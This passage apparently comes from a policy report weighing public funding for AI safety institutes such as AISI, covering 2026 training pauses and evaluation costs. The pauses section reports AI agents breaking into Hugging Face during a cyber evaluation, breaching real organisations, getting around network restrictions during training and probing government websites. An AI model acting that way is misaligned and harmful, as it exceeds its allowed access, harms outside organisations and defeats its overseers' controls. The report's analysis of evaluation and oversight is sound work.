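AISI isn't asking for such powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's aim as helping the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards. This approach may keep companies willing to cooperate, but it leaves them free to ignore advice that would cost them money.

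### The 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their own incidents. The pauses look like the kind of change that safety funding is supposed to produce, but they may not be a result of it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, the company reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

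OpenAI announced a much broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an OpenAI agent that had got around network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to OpenAI agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Public money was therefore probably not the main cause of these pauses. The companies had strong reasons to stop, including legal risk, angry governments and the danger of losing control of their systems. AISI's incident may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, since it happened during an external cyber evaluation and mostly involved an Anthropic model. But Anthropic would have had its own three breaches to deal with even if AISI had found nothing.

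Defenders of public evaluators can reply that a pause is useful only if someone works out what went wrong and what to fix. After its own incident, AISI published the causes, examined in October why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and within two months had tested GPT-6 Astra for similar attacks in simulation. Developers can now use such tests to check whether the behaviour has stopped.

That is a real contribution, but organisations outside government can make it too. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and AISI planned to ask METR for an independent review of AISI's own incident. The case for public money is strongest where investigators need secret information or where a company would rather not let outsiders investigate.

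### What the money has bought

British funding has clearly led to findings. It let AISI build hard tests, run them on unreleased models and share its tools, while the smaller institutes have produced much less of this kind of work. Britain's early start, supply of researchers and links with developers may explain part of that gap. Only one institute has had a very large budget, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap money alone explains.

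Most of the cost of the tests was in building the range, securing it and employing people who could interpret the results. Eight specialists working on such a range for five months, at a full cost of £150,000 a year each, would cost £500,000. By comparison, at the median costs, the 23 successful Zero Energy runs used about $7,000 worth of AI, which is less than AISI's annual budget averages per hour.

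There is probably a minimum useful budget for testing frontier models. As a rough estimate, an institute with 20 technical staff at £150,000 each and £2 million a year for computers and security would need £5 million a year. The Canadian institute's C$10 million a year is worth about that much, but it also has to fund research grants. Australia's A$29.9 million, if it has to last five years, comes to only about £3 million a year and would have to cover a very wide range of risks.

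An institute below that level can still be useful if it takes on narrower work. Two or three experts can write guidance, join a shared fund or test open-weight models in a local language. They can't repeat AISI's pre-release tests across cyber, biological and other risks, and if they tried to cover all of these, they would probably find little that developers don't already know.

The record doesn't show how much more safety each extra pound buys above the minimum. More money could pay for additional testers and better security, but it wouldn't have restored access during those 17 days. The minimum is likely to rise. AISI's older security arrangements were good enough for earlier models but not for Mythos 5, and Zero Energy lasted for much less time than AISI expected. An institute with a flat budget could fall below the minimum within a few years.
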